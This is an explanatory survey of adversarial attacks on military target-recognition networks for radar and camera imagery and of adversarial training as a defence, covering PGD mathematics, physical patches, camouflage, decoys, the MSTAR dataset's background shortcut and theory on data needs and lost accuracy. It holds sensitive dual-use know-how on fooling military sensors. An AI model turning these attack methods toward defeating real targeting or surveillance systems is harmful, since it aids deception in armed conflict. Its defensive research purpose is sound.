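# Adversarial training of military target-recognition models and its costs

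## How target-recognition models are fooled and how adversarial training works

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds or names military objects, such as tanks, ships and aircraft, in sensor data. Armed forces have worked on it for decades because cameras and radars produce more imagery than analysts can read. Modern ATR relies on neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules about what a tank looks like. Someone who changes the input in the right way, sometimes by an amount no person would notice, can make a network give a wrong answer. An input altered to cause such an error is called an adversarial example.

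Adversarial training is the best-known defence. Engineers attack their own model during training and teach it the correct label for each altered input. Military users need to know whether the resistance holds outside the laboratory, how much the training reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs, and how much extra data and computing it requires.

### What the sensors record

A visible-light camera records reflected light. It captures colour and fine detail but fails in darkness, fog and smoke. A thermal infrared camera records the heat that objects radiate, so it works at night, and a running engine or a sun-warmed hull stands out. Its images have no colour, and the same vehicle looks quite different when hot and when cold.

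In synthetic aperture radar (SAR), a moving aircraft or satellite sends out microwave pulses and collects the echoes at successive points along its path. Software then combines the echoes in phase to form an image (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, *SAIPAS*, 2025). Because the radar supplies its own illumination and microwaves pass through cloud and smoke, SAR works day and night in nearly any weather. But its images are hard to read. A vehicle appears as a scatter of bright points where its surfaces send energy back, with a dark radar shadow behind it and a speckled background that radar engineers call clutter. *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, 2021) notes that an untrained person cannot tell one vehicle from another in such images. Users therefore depend on software, and Lemeire and colleagues point out that attackers don't need to be visually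 subtle.

Instead of an image, some radars produce a range profile, a single line of numbers giving the strength of the echo at each distance from the radar. A profile is quicker to acquire than a SAR image because, as *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) explains, the radar does not have to gather echoes coherently over a long period. But a profile loses information, because echoes from all parts of a vehicle at the same distance are added together. Different targets can give similar profiles from some directions, and a target's profile changes as it turns. In *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness*, Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab (2026) tested networks on profiles of ten military vehicles. One network scored 89.5% without being given the angle between the vehicle's heading and the radar, and 95.2% with it.

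The models that read this data are either classifiers or detectors. A classifier receives an image that already contains one object and assigns it one class. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector as receiving a whole scene and returning a box, a confidence score and a class for each object. An ordinary classifier has to pick one of the classes it knows, so it can be fooled only into picking the wrong one. A detector can misclassify a vehicle, miss it, or report one that is not there. Much of the radar research tests classifiers on small cut-out images, while research on aerial photographs more often tests detectors, and this alone makes the two bodies of research hard to compare.

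### An adversarial example, worked through

Training a network requires a loss, a number that is large when the network's answer is bad. Training adjusts the network's parameters to bring the loss down. An attack leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to push the loss up. Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, a study of SAR classifiers on small onboard chips, define the adversarial example $\tilde{x}$ of an image $x$ with true label $y$ as

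$$\tilde{x} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x'), y)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ is the loss. The image $\tilde{x}$ is the worst one for the model within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. This distance is called the perturbation budget. Researchers most often measure it by the largest change to any single pixel, though some use the overall size of the change or the number of pixels changed. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, a common budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. Wickramasinghe and colleagues also use this budget for radar, partly because people would not notice the change. That reason is weaker for SAR, because people struggle to read SAR images anyway.

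Nobody can solve this maximisation exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in repeated small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t), y)\right)$$

The attacker uses the gradient $\nabla_x L$ to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss. PGD keeps only the gradient's sign, moves every pixel by the step size $\alpha$ in that direction, and then applies the projection $\Pi$, which brings any pixel outside the budget back within it.

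A toy case with three pixels shows the arithmetic. Suppose the pixels have brightness 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80, and a very simple classifier computes the score

$$s = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3 - 1$$

and answers "tank" if $s$ is positive and "truck" if it is negative. The image shows a tank. Its score is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.20, so the answer is right, but only just. The usual loss for a true tank is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$, here 0.60, and its gradient with respect to the pixels is (−0.90, 1.35, −0.45). The signs are minus, plus, minus. So the attacker should darken the first and third pixels and brighten the second. With a step of 0.03 and a budget of 0.05, the attack runs as follows.

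| Stage | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| After step 1 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Step 2, before projection | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.74 | −0.16 | 0.78 |
| Step 2, after projection | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.10 | 0.74 |

The first step nearly changes the classification and stays within the budget, so the projection has no effect. The second step would move each pixel 0.06 from its original value. The projection reduces that change to 0.05, and the model still classifies the image as "truck".

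With a budget of 8/255, the score could have fallen by at most 0.19, and the model would still have classified the image as a tank. A claim that a model is "robust" is therefore meaningful only if it states the budget. The toy example also hints at why invisible changes can work on real images. Its score moved by 0.30 because three small changes all pushed it in the same direction. A radar image of 128 by 128 pixels has 16,384 pixels to change, so much smaller changes can add up to a large shift in the score.

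The fast gradient sign method requires less computation because it makes the whole allowed change to the image in one step. In the toy case it would produce exactly the same image, because the signs of the gradient never change. In a real network the signs change as the image changes, so several small steps usually produce an image that increases the model's error more than one large step would.

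### Training against the attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses. They wrote it as a single problem with two parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

The inner part is the attack. For each training image, it finds the change $\delta$ that increases the loss most, where $S$ is the set of changes within the budget. The outer part is the training, which searches for parameters that keep the average loss low on those worst cases.

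In practice, the training program runs PGD on a batch of images against the current model, computes the loss on the attacked images with their true labels, and updates the parameters. It then repeats the process with the next batch. It generates new adversarial examples each time because the old ones were built to exploit parameters that have since changed. Each PGD step needs its own pass through the network, and these passes account for most of the extra computing.

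In the toy case, the attacked image scores −0.10. A single training step on it (at a learning rate of 1, far larger than anyone would use) moves the weights from (2, −3, 1) to about (2.24, −2.87, 1.39) and the constant from −1 to about −0.48. The same attacked image now scores 0.86, so the model classifies it as a tank by a clear margin. The example makes training look a little too easy, because much of the gain comes from the constant, which makes every image look more like a tank. A real batch would also include trucks, attacked in the opposite direction, and training on them would push the constant back down.

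If the loss stays low for every change in $S$, then no attack within $S$ can fool the model on those images. But PGD only approximates the worst case. Mądry and colleagues tested the approximation by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attacks ended at many different places, but the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that attacks relying on gradients would not find anything much worse, though they allowed that isolated worse points might exist. This is decent evidence for the images they used, which were handwritten digits and small photographs. Their argument doesn't cover changes outside $S$, which an opponent could make with paint.

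### Four threats that are easy to confuse

The mathematics above describes small changes to every pixel. To make them directly, an opponent must break into the system and alter the digital image after the sensor records it and before the model processes it. Someone with that access could perhaps delete or replace the image instead, so the attack is less realistic in war than its prominence in the literature suggests. Researchers use it because it is easy to define and repeat. Physical attacks are harder. Wang and colleagues observe that nobody can repaint the sky, so these attacks have to work through the object itself or something near it.

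An adversarial patch is a printable pattern covering a limited area of an object or scene. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) traces the idea to work by Brown and colleagues in 2017. A patch alters few pixels but can alter them by any amount, whereas the usual attack budget allows only small changes to many pixels. The opponent needs a visible surface to put the patch on, and the sensor must come close enough, at a suitable angle, to pick up the pattern. A typical test uses a patch on a car's roof, meant to hide the car from an overhead camera. Patches work best on flat surfaces and from a narrow range of views, according to Wang and colleagues, and a tank has few flat surfaces.

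Vehicle-scale camouflage addresses that limitation by covering the vehicle's surface with a pattern that should work from many angles. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) credits Zhang and colleagues with the first such camouflage and notes the military importance of the research. The opponent must control the paint or wrapping of the entire vehicle, reproduce the colours as designed, and keep mud, nets and stowed equipment from spoiling them. If the pattern is designed on a computer, its success also depends on how closely the simulated vehicle resembles the real one. A pattern of colours may also have no effect on a thermal camera or a radar.

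A decoy is an object built to be mistaken for a target, such as an inflatable tank. The opponent doesn't need to alter the real vehicle or know anything about the model. They need only a place to put the decoy and enough likeness to a target in whatever the sensor records, such as shape, heat or radar echo. Decoys are one kind of confuser, the ATR literature's term for any non-target object that resembles a target to the sensor, including objects not built to deceive, such as a farm tractor.

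In training, a patched or camouflaged tank should be labeled "tank" and a decoy "not a tank". The min-max objective searches near a real image and keeps that image's label, so it produces no examples of decoys, and engineers have to add them separately.

An opponent can also try to fool radar-based models by placing passive reflecting objects on or near the vehicle. The literature calls these attacks physical, but Lemeire and colleagues, who work on them, report that every evaluation so far has been a simulation and that nobody has demonstrated one against a SAR system in flight.

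### What the opponent knows

In a full-knowledge ("white-box") attack, the opponent has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute its gradients, as in the toy case. An opponent who captures a drone carrying the model might come close to this. In a transfer attack, the opponent builds the attack against one model and uses it on another, hoping that the two share weaknesses. A transfer attack is the more likely of the two when the model is secret.

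A model can be much more accurate against transfer attacks than against full-knowledge attacks. The small-photograph model that Mądry and colleagues trained classified 64% of images correctly against transfer attacks, but only 46% against their strongest full-knowledge attack. A defence that looks good against transfer attacks may therefore only have been tested against weak attacks.

In an adaptive attack, the opponent knows the defence and optimises the attack against the defended model. If an engineer adds a filter that finds patches and blanks them out, an attacker who has the network's parameters but ignores the filter will probably fail, and that failure is little evidence that the filter is robust. A fair test lets the attacker design a patch that gets past both the filter and the network. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of car detection from overhead cameras that shares its name with the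 radar work, distinguishes transfer attacks, made without knowledge of the defence, from attacks that take the defence into account. It judges defences by the second kind because those attacks are hardest on the defender. With plain adversarial training, the defence is in the parameters themselves, so running PGD afresh on the trained model already counts as a basic adaptive attack.

### What the numbers measure

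Clean accuracy is the share of untampered inputs that a model gets right, while robust accuracy is the share it gets right under a stated attack with a stated budget. Wickramasinghe and colleagues, for example, define robustness as accuracy under PGD, which is a good definition but does not cover everything an enemy might do.

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its goal. Researchers count it in different ways, so it only sometimes equals 100% minus robust accuracy. If a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly before an attack and 45 after it, its robust accuracy is 45%. If researchers count only the answers that the attack changed from right to wrong, the attack success rate is 45 out of 90, or 50%. If they count every wrong answer, it is 55%.

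The first way of counting can also make a poor model look good. Suppose an attack cuts model A's accuracy from 60% to 48% and model B's from 95% to 57%. The attack succeeds on 20% of A's correct answers and 40% of B's, so A looks twice as tough, but B is still right more often under attack. The success rate also depends on the attack's goal. Making a model label a tank as a school bus is harder than making it output any label except "tank", so attacks that aim for a specific wrong label will usually show a lower success rate.

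Detectors need other measures because they can miss objects or report ones that are not there. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Lowering the confidence required to report an object raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision summarizes this trade-off in one number for each class, and mean average precision (mAP) averages those numbers across classes. The result depends on how closely a predicted box must overlap the true one, a threshold that differs between studies. Some papers instead report the drop in the detector's confidence, which can mislead. If a system reports everything above 0.50, a fall from 0.90 to 0.60 does not change what it reports, but a fall from 0.52 to 0.48 makes it miss the vehicle.

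In physical tests, an attack's success also depends on distance, angle and light. In an outdoor trial for *AdROD* (2026), a defence for self-driving cars, a vehicle with a camera approached a stop sign that carried a printed patch. Against the undefended detector, the patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres. Its success rate was 0.78 from 12 to 8 metres, 1.00 from 8 to 4 metres, and 0.46 closer than that. A paper could accurately report any of these figures for the same patch and detector. Missing an object in one frame also doesn't mean the system has lost it, because a system that tracks objects over time may recover in the next frame. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), a review, recommends that researchers report how long an attack persists and how well it works across different sensors. Wang and colleagues note that the field still lacks a uniform standard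 for physical tests. Without one, success rates of 70% in one paper and 40% in another may differ only because the test conditions did.

### MSTAR, and what a model learns from it

Most radar results rest on MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a public set of measured SAR images from the 1990s released by the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the research agency DARPA. Its standard test covers ten vehicle classes: two tanks, four lighter armoured vehicles, a self-propelled howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. The training set has 3,671 images, taken with the radar pointing 17° below the horizontal, and the test set has 3,203, taken at 15°. SAMPLE, a later set that pairs measured images with simulated ones, takes its measurements of five vehicles from MSTAR.

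The two sets differ by only two degrees and are otherwise almost identical. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) point out in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* that both contain exactly the same vehicles, in the same configuration and the same places. A model can therefore learn which patch of grass goes with which vehicle. The scenes are all flat grassland, but the height, density and water content of the vegetation affect the echo.

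Researchers have known about the problem since the mid-2000s. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured it with a modern network that scored 99.1% on whole images. When Shaya blanked out the central square containing the vehicle in both training and test images, leaving only a 16-pixel-wide border of background, the network still scored 73.3%, compared with 10% for guessing.

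The vehicle alone is also enough, since a network that Shaya trained only on the vehicles reached 98.5%. But a network that gets both the vehicle and the clutter will use both. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, used a method from game theory to divide the credit for correct answers between vehicle, shadow and clutter. Across eight networks, the clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50%. In the network with the best test accuracy, the clutter's share was 50% and the vehicle's was only 27%.

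This complicates testing a defence. PGD on a whole MSTAR image can alter the grass as well as the vehicle, and adversarial training may make a model more robust partly by protecting what it has learned about the grass. Enemy vehicles in the field will be on different ground, where a model with high robust accuracy on MSTAR could still fail even without an attack.

Shaya found the same shortcut in ATRNet-STAR, a much larger Chinese dataset released in 2025 that covers 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes. Accuracy was still 63.3% after the vehicle was removed from the images. When the test images came from scenes absent from training, the background lowered accuracy, which was 22.8% on whole images and 30.8% on images of the vehicle alone.

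Shaya also left some vehicles out of the training images at one viewing angle, a kind of gap found in any real reference library. When the nearest training images of those vehicles were 45° away from the test angle, the network misidentified 89.5% of the test images of them, without any attack, as other vehicles it had been trained on at that angle.

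## What theory says about data needs and lost accuracy

Training a model to resist attacks seems to take more data than training it for ordinary recognition, and in most experiments it also lowers accuracy on clean images. Theorists have tried to establish whether these drawbacks are unavoidable or whether better training methods could remove them. They work with simplified mathematical models of data, so how well their results apply to real imagery depends on how closely it resembles those models.

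### Why robustness can take more examples

The best-known result on data needs comes from Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They assume two classes, say tanks and trucks, and images with $d$ pixels. Every tank image is the same fixed pattern $\theta$ plus random noise. Every truck image is that pattern with all its signs reversed, plus noise:

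$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z$$

The label $y$ is +1 for a tank and −1 for a truck, $z$ is noise drawn independently for each pixel from a bell curve, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. A typical entry of $\theta$ has magnitude about 1. Since $\sigma$ can be as large as a small constant times $d^{1/4}$, the noise in each pixel of a large enough image can be much stronger than the pattern.

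Even so, one labelled image is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The classifier multiplies a new image by the labelled one, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products. The pattern contributes about 1 per pixel, always toward the correct label, for a total of about $d$. The noise contributes positive and negative amounts that largely cancel, and their total stays below $d$ when $\sigma$ is at the permitted level.

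As in the three-pixel example, an attacker's changes of $\varepsilon$ per pixel can all push the score the wrong way, so nothing cancels. The damage is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the sizes of the classifier's weights. With one training image, those weights are mostly noise of size $\sigma$. Averaging $n$ training images shrinks the noise in the weights to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which gives roughly

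$$\text{pattern} \approx d, \qquad \text{damage} \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\,d$$

The pattern wins once $n$ exceeds about $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$. Since $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, the requirement is on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples.

No algorithm can do much better than averaging. Schmidt and colleagues prove that with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, every learning algorithm has a robust error of nearly one half, no better than guessing. With so few examples, the best possible estimate of $\theta$ has entries no larger than $\varepsilon$. The attacker can therefore subtract the whole estimate from every tank image and add it to every truck image, so that nothing learned from the examples can distinguish the two. This attack depends only on the training images and works on any model trained on them. In this setting,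 keeping the network secret would not protect it from an opponent who has the same images, and MSTAR is public.

Increasing image size from 32 by 32 pixels to 128 by 128 raises $d$ from 1,024 to 16,384. The bound is proportional to $\sqrt{d}/\log d$, which rises from 32/6.93 = 4.6 to 128/9.70 = 13.2. At a fixed budget, the minimum number of examples therefore grows by a factor of about 2.9. Doubling the budget would quadruple that minimum.

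These figures show the direction of the effect, but they can't be used to forecast whether 3,671 images are enough, because the theorem leaves its constants unspecified. The theorem also treats pixels as independent, although neighbouring pixels in a real image resemble each other, and gives each class one fixed pattern, although a vehicle looks different from each side. The assumption about noise matters most. In the example above, the permitted noise in each pixel doubles as the image grows, because $d^{1/4}$ goes from 5.7 to 11.3, but a real sensor doesn't become noisier when the image is cropped larger. If $\sigma$ stayed fixed, the requirement of about $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$ examples would hardly depend on image size.

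Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that real images may have less noise, and that an algorithm with prior knowledge of what the images look like could need fewer examples. They also give a case in which no extra examples are needed. If every pixel is either black or white, a classifier can undo any small change by rounding each pixel to the nearer of the two, and one example is again enough. Rounding helped on handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images.

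Their experiments broadly support the theory. A network they trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, compared with about 87% of untouched ones. On photographs of house numbers, where they had over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

### The 2026 results on sample size

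Two proofs appear to contradict this. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently showed that robustness need not increase the worst-case data requirement by more than a constant factor. The requirement depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is, defined as the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. The earlier bound could grow exponentially with the VC dimension, while the new one grows in proportion to it, as the bound for ordinary learning does.

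The proofs are compatible with the older result because they cover the worst case, while Schmidt and colleagues studied data that are far easier. A linear classifier on 16,384 pixels has a VC dimension of about 16,384, so the worst-case guarantee requires a number of examples of that order even without an attacker. In the Schmidt setting, robustness raises the requirement from one example to on the order of $\sqrt{d}$, or 128, which is still well within the worst-case figure. Real radar data also seem much easier than the worst case, since large networks reach 99% on MSTAR from a few thousand images. The new guarantees therefore don't rule out needing substantially more data for robustness on a set like MSTAR.

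They also don't apply to adversarial training as engineers normally do it. An earlier theorem by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed that for some families of classifiers, a single model that fits all its attacked training examples can still fail on new ones, however much data it gets. The 2026 methods instead train many models on random subsets of the data and combine their predictions by vote. Each model may misclassify some altered versions of a given image, but those versions differ between models, so the attacker must find one that fools most of the models at once.

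Training with less data takes more computing. Montasser proves that for some families of classifiers, the number of training runs must grow exponentially with the VC dimension, even with unlimited examples. For linear classifiers on 16,384 pixels, the guarantee requires on the order of 16,000 runs, whereas in ordinary learning three models and a vote are enough. Both proofs also assume that the engineer knows in advance every change the attacker can make, which an army facing unfamiliar camouflage does not know.

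Aiming to resist most input changes instead of all of them can also reduce the data requirement. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a case in which resisting all but a tiny share of possible changes needs no more data than ordinary learning, while resisting every change needs far more. The weaker goal suits dust, rain and sensor noise, which aren't chosen to fool the model, but an opponent with a copy of the model would search for the changes that still fool it.

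### Whether clean accuracy has to fall

Adversarial training might also reduce accuracy, even with more data. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which a robust model must be less accurate on untampered inputs, no matter how many training examples it has.

Each input in their example has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. It might represent the outline of a turret, which is usually visible but sometimes hidden. Each of the $d$ weak features is a random number with a standard deviation of 1, and its average is shifted by a tiny amount $\eta$ towards the correct label. A weak feature might represent a faint difference in brightness.

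Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta$ is 0.03. One weak feature alone is nearly useless, but the average of all of them has a mean of 0.03 in the right direction and a spread of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training will rely on this average because the strong feature is correct only 95% of the time.

If the attacker changes every feature by 0.06, the mean of the weak features moves from 0.03 to −0.03, and its sign is wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature moves only from 1 to 0.94 and keeps its sign. A model that uses the strong feature alone is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, so it is much more robust but loses about five points of clean accuracy.

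A model cannot get around this by combining the features more cleverly. Take an attacked tank whose strong feature correctly indicates "tank" while its weak features now indicate "truck". It looks the same as an untampered truck whose strong feature happens to be wrong. Such trucks and their mirror-image tanks make up 5% of normal inputs. A model with 99% clean accuracy can afford to get at most a fifth of that 5% wrong, so it must trust the weak features in at least four-fifths of these cases, and each time it does so it is wrong about the attacked input that looks the same. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%. In general, for a clean error of $\delta$ and a strong feature that is right with probability $p$,

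$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, dispute that real images behave like this. They measured the distance between images of different classes as the largest difference in any one pixel. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes differs by 0.212, while attacks usually change each pixel by at most 0.031. For the house numbers, the closest pair differs by 0.094 against the same limit, after they excluded three images that were duplicated with conflicting labels or very noisy.

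If all classes are at least $2r$ apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. An image moved by less than $r$ is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other class, so choosing the nearest class always gives the right answer. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and isn't inherent.

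The proof by Yang and colleagues is sound, but their measurement supports it less well than it seems to. The rule depends on the distance to every possible image of a class, not only to those in a data set, and a data set can look widely separated even when the underlying classes overlap. In the example with 10,000 weak features, the features are so noisy that any two inputs will almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one of them, while the attack budget is only 0.06. The measurement would therefore show wide separation in data for which Tsipras and colleagues proved that the conflict exists. Yang and colleagues concede that their measurements don't establish perfect accuracy and robustness for the underlying distribution. They expect close pairs to be rare, but the conflict remains in the example even though close pairs are practically absent.

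Radar images would probably pass the same test for the same bad reason, because speckle makes even two images of the same vehicle differ strongly in some pixel. Classes are more likely to overlap in range profiles, where different vehicles can look alike from some directions.

Training methods do account for some of the loss, though. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found that ordinary training gave 93.8% clean accuracy and 0% under a ten-step PGD attack, while adversarial training gave 83.5% and 43.5%. They then added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it depends less on any one of them. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the model's answer when the input is perturbed within the budget, dropout raised clean accuracy on the house numbers from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Ordinary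 training with dropout still had the best clean accuracy, at 96.7%.

Model size may also contribute to the lost accuracy. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) cites a proposal by Nakkiran that accuracy falls because the classifiers are too simple to be both accurate and robust. This would matter for the small networks that fit on a drone or a missile. But *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, in all but the simplest case of its bell-curve model, adversarial training reduces clean accuracy even with unlimited data. The theoretical dispute is unresolved, and no current method reliably avoids the loss in practice.

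Two qualifications apply for military users. First, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise accuracy on unaltered images when there are few training images, because the attacked copies serve as extra examples. The effect was clear for handwritten digits and weaker for photographs, and it reversed as the training set grew. With a small set of radar images, accuracy might rise or fall. Second, if adversarial training makes a network rely less on the grass in MSTAR images, its MSTAR test score will fall, but it loses nothing that would have helped on different ground.

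### Resisting one kind of change at the expense of another

Both features in that example are vulnerable to some kind of attack. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) used the same data to study an attacker who can choose between changing every part of the input slightly and changing a few parts by a large amount.

A model that relies on the strong feature resists the small change of 0.06 to every feature, but it fails if an attacker changes that one feature by 2, from +1 to −1. A total change of 2 makes no practical difference to a model that adds up the 10,000 weak features, because their sum is about 300 with a spread of 100. But changing each of them by 0.06 shifts the sum by 600 and reverses its sign.

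Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for these two budgets, every possible classifier has an error rate of at least one half when averaged over the two attacks. They prove a nearly identical result when pairing small changes everywhere with shifts and rotations of the image, which can move the strong feature to a position the model doesn't use. An attacker can also combine weaker versions of both, and for linear classifiers on these data the combination does more harm than either attack at full strength.

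The comparison with military attacks is loose but useful. Training against PGD's small changes may teach a model to depend on a few prominent features, which an opponent can cover with a patch, a net or a sheet of plywood.

Real networks lose much less accuracy than the theorem's worst case. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, training against several attacks usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with a model trained for each attack alone. One network did much worse. It was trained on handwritten digits against three kinds of pixel change and looked robust to all of them under gradient-based attacks, but its accuracy fell to 52% under attacks that don't use gradients, because training had made the gradients uninformative without making the network much harder to fool. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Tramèr and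 Boneh's figures could be somewhat high, because they apparently did not restart their attacks from several random points.

Conflicts between defenses can be one-sided. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measured how training a CIFAR-10 model against each of 21 attacks affected its resistance to the others. Training against small pixel changes improved resistance to most "semantic" attacks, which resemble natural corruptions of an image, but training against most semantic attacks reduced resistance to small pixel changes. Because adding an attack to the training set can weaken resistance to others, engineers have to check the effect of each addition.

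### Replacing labelled images with unlabelled or generated ones

Some of the extra examples needed for robustness can be unlabelled. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used the bell-curve model of Schmidt and colleagues to prove that, with enough unlabelled examples, robust accuracy needs no more labels than ordinary accuracy does. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reduces the requirement to a single labelled example in the same model.

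In self-training, engineers first train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images and use it to label the others. They then run adversarial training on all the images. This works because an ordinary classifier is already accurate on untampered images, so most of its labels are right, and the final model needs training on many different images to keep its output stable when images are slightly altered.

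Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. At a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 62.5%, against 55.4% for the best earlier model trained on CIFAR-10 alone, and clean accuracy was 89.7%, against 84.9%. On the house-number images, 531,000 extra images raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0% without their labels and to 86.4% with them. Training on 8,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images plus the unlabelled ones beat adversarial training on all 50,000 labelled images. The returns diminished as images were added, with the first 100,000 unlabelled images giving about half the gain of the full 500,000.

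Generated images can also help. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) reached 70.7%, 4.6 points above the previous best, by adding images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, without using outside photographs. Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2022) found in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process* that generated images help most when their classes are easy to tell apart.

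"No outside photographs" can be misleading, though. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) used a million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10 and notes that their makers had filtered them with a model trained on 940 million images. The training data for such a general-purpose model includes many pictures of cats and lorries, but probably very few radar images of a particular air-defence vehicle.

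### An army with few pictures of its opponent's vehicles

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 labelled training images per class, and MSTAR has about 370. For a vehicle an opponent has only recently fielded, an army might have a few dozen images, mostly taken at parades and from the front. It may also have a vast archive of unlabelled surveillance imagery, so self-training looks attractive.

The method requires a classifier that already works on untampered images. Unlabelled data can make an accurate model robust, but a model trained without rear views of a vehicle will mislabel those views, and adversarial training will then reinforce those errors.

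Most images in an unlabelled surveillance archive will also not show targets. In the bell-curve model of Carmon and colleagues, if only a tenth of the unlabelled images are relevant, the method needs ten times as many relevant images than if all were relevant, and so a hundred times as many images in total. Their experiments showed clear gains even when half the images were irrelevant. But their unlabelled photographs came from the same collection as CIFAR-10, and they used a classifier to pick out the likely matches. Surveillance imagery with a few target vehicles per thousand frames is a much harder starting point. It can also contain decoys. If the first classifier labels an inflatable tank "tank", the second stage will train the final model to keep that wrong label even when the image is altered by an attacker.

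An army could instead start adversarial training on vehicles that it can photograph freely, including its own, before training on the target vehicles. Carmon and colleagues cite an experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues, who trained a network adversarially on a larger labelled collection of images before training it on CIFAR-10. The network reached 57.4% robust accuracy, against 45.8% for the model of Mądry and colleagues, though its accuracy fell to 52.9% on a sample of the test set when the attack restarted 1,000 times. This result does not guarantee that robustness learned on one army's tanks would carry over to another's.

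A generator trained on a few dozen frontal pictures of a vehicle has no information about what the vehicle looks like from behind. The usual way to supply that information is to build a three-dimensional model of the vehicle and compute its image from every angle, but the computed images are useful only to the extent that they match measured ones.

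## Laboratory results on radar target classifiers

Radar researchers have only a few hundred labelled images of each vehicle, so in theory adversarial training should reduce their classifiers' accuracy and protect them only partly. Their experiments mostly support this. Nearly all the experiments digitally alter the pixels of measured images, usually from MSTAR, which an opponent could do only after breaking into the system.

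### How undefended networks fail

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust SAR Target Recognition*, trained nine networks on MSTAR in the ordinary way. Accuracy on clean images ranged from 95.0% to 99.8%, but no network stayed above 2.4% under a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. ResNet18, a mid-sized, general-purpose image network, dropped from 97.65% to 2.02%. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%, and the networks did worse because PGD pushes each image away from its true class.

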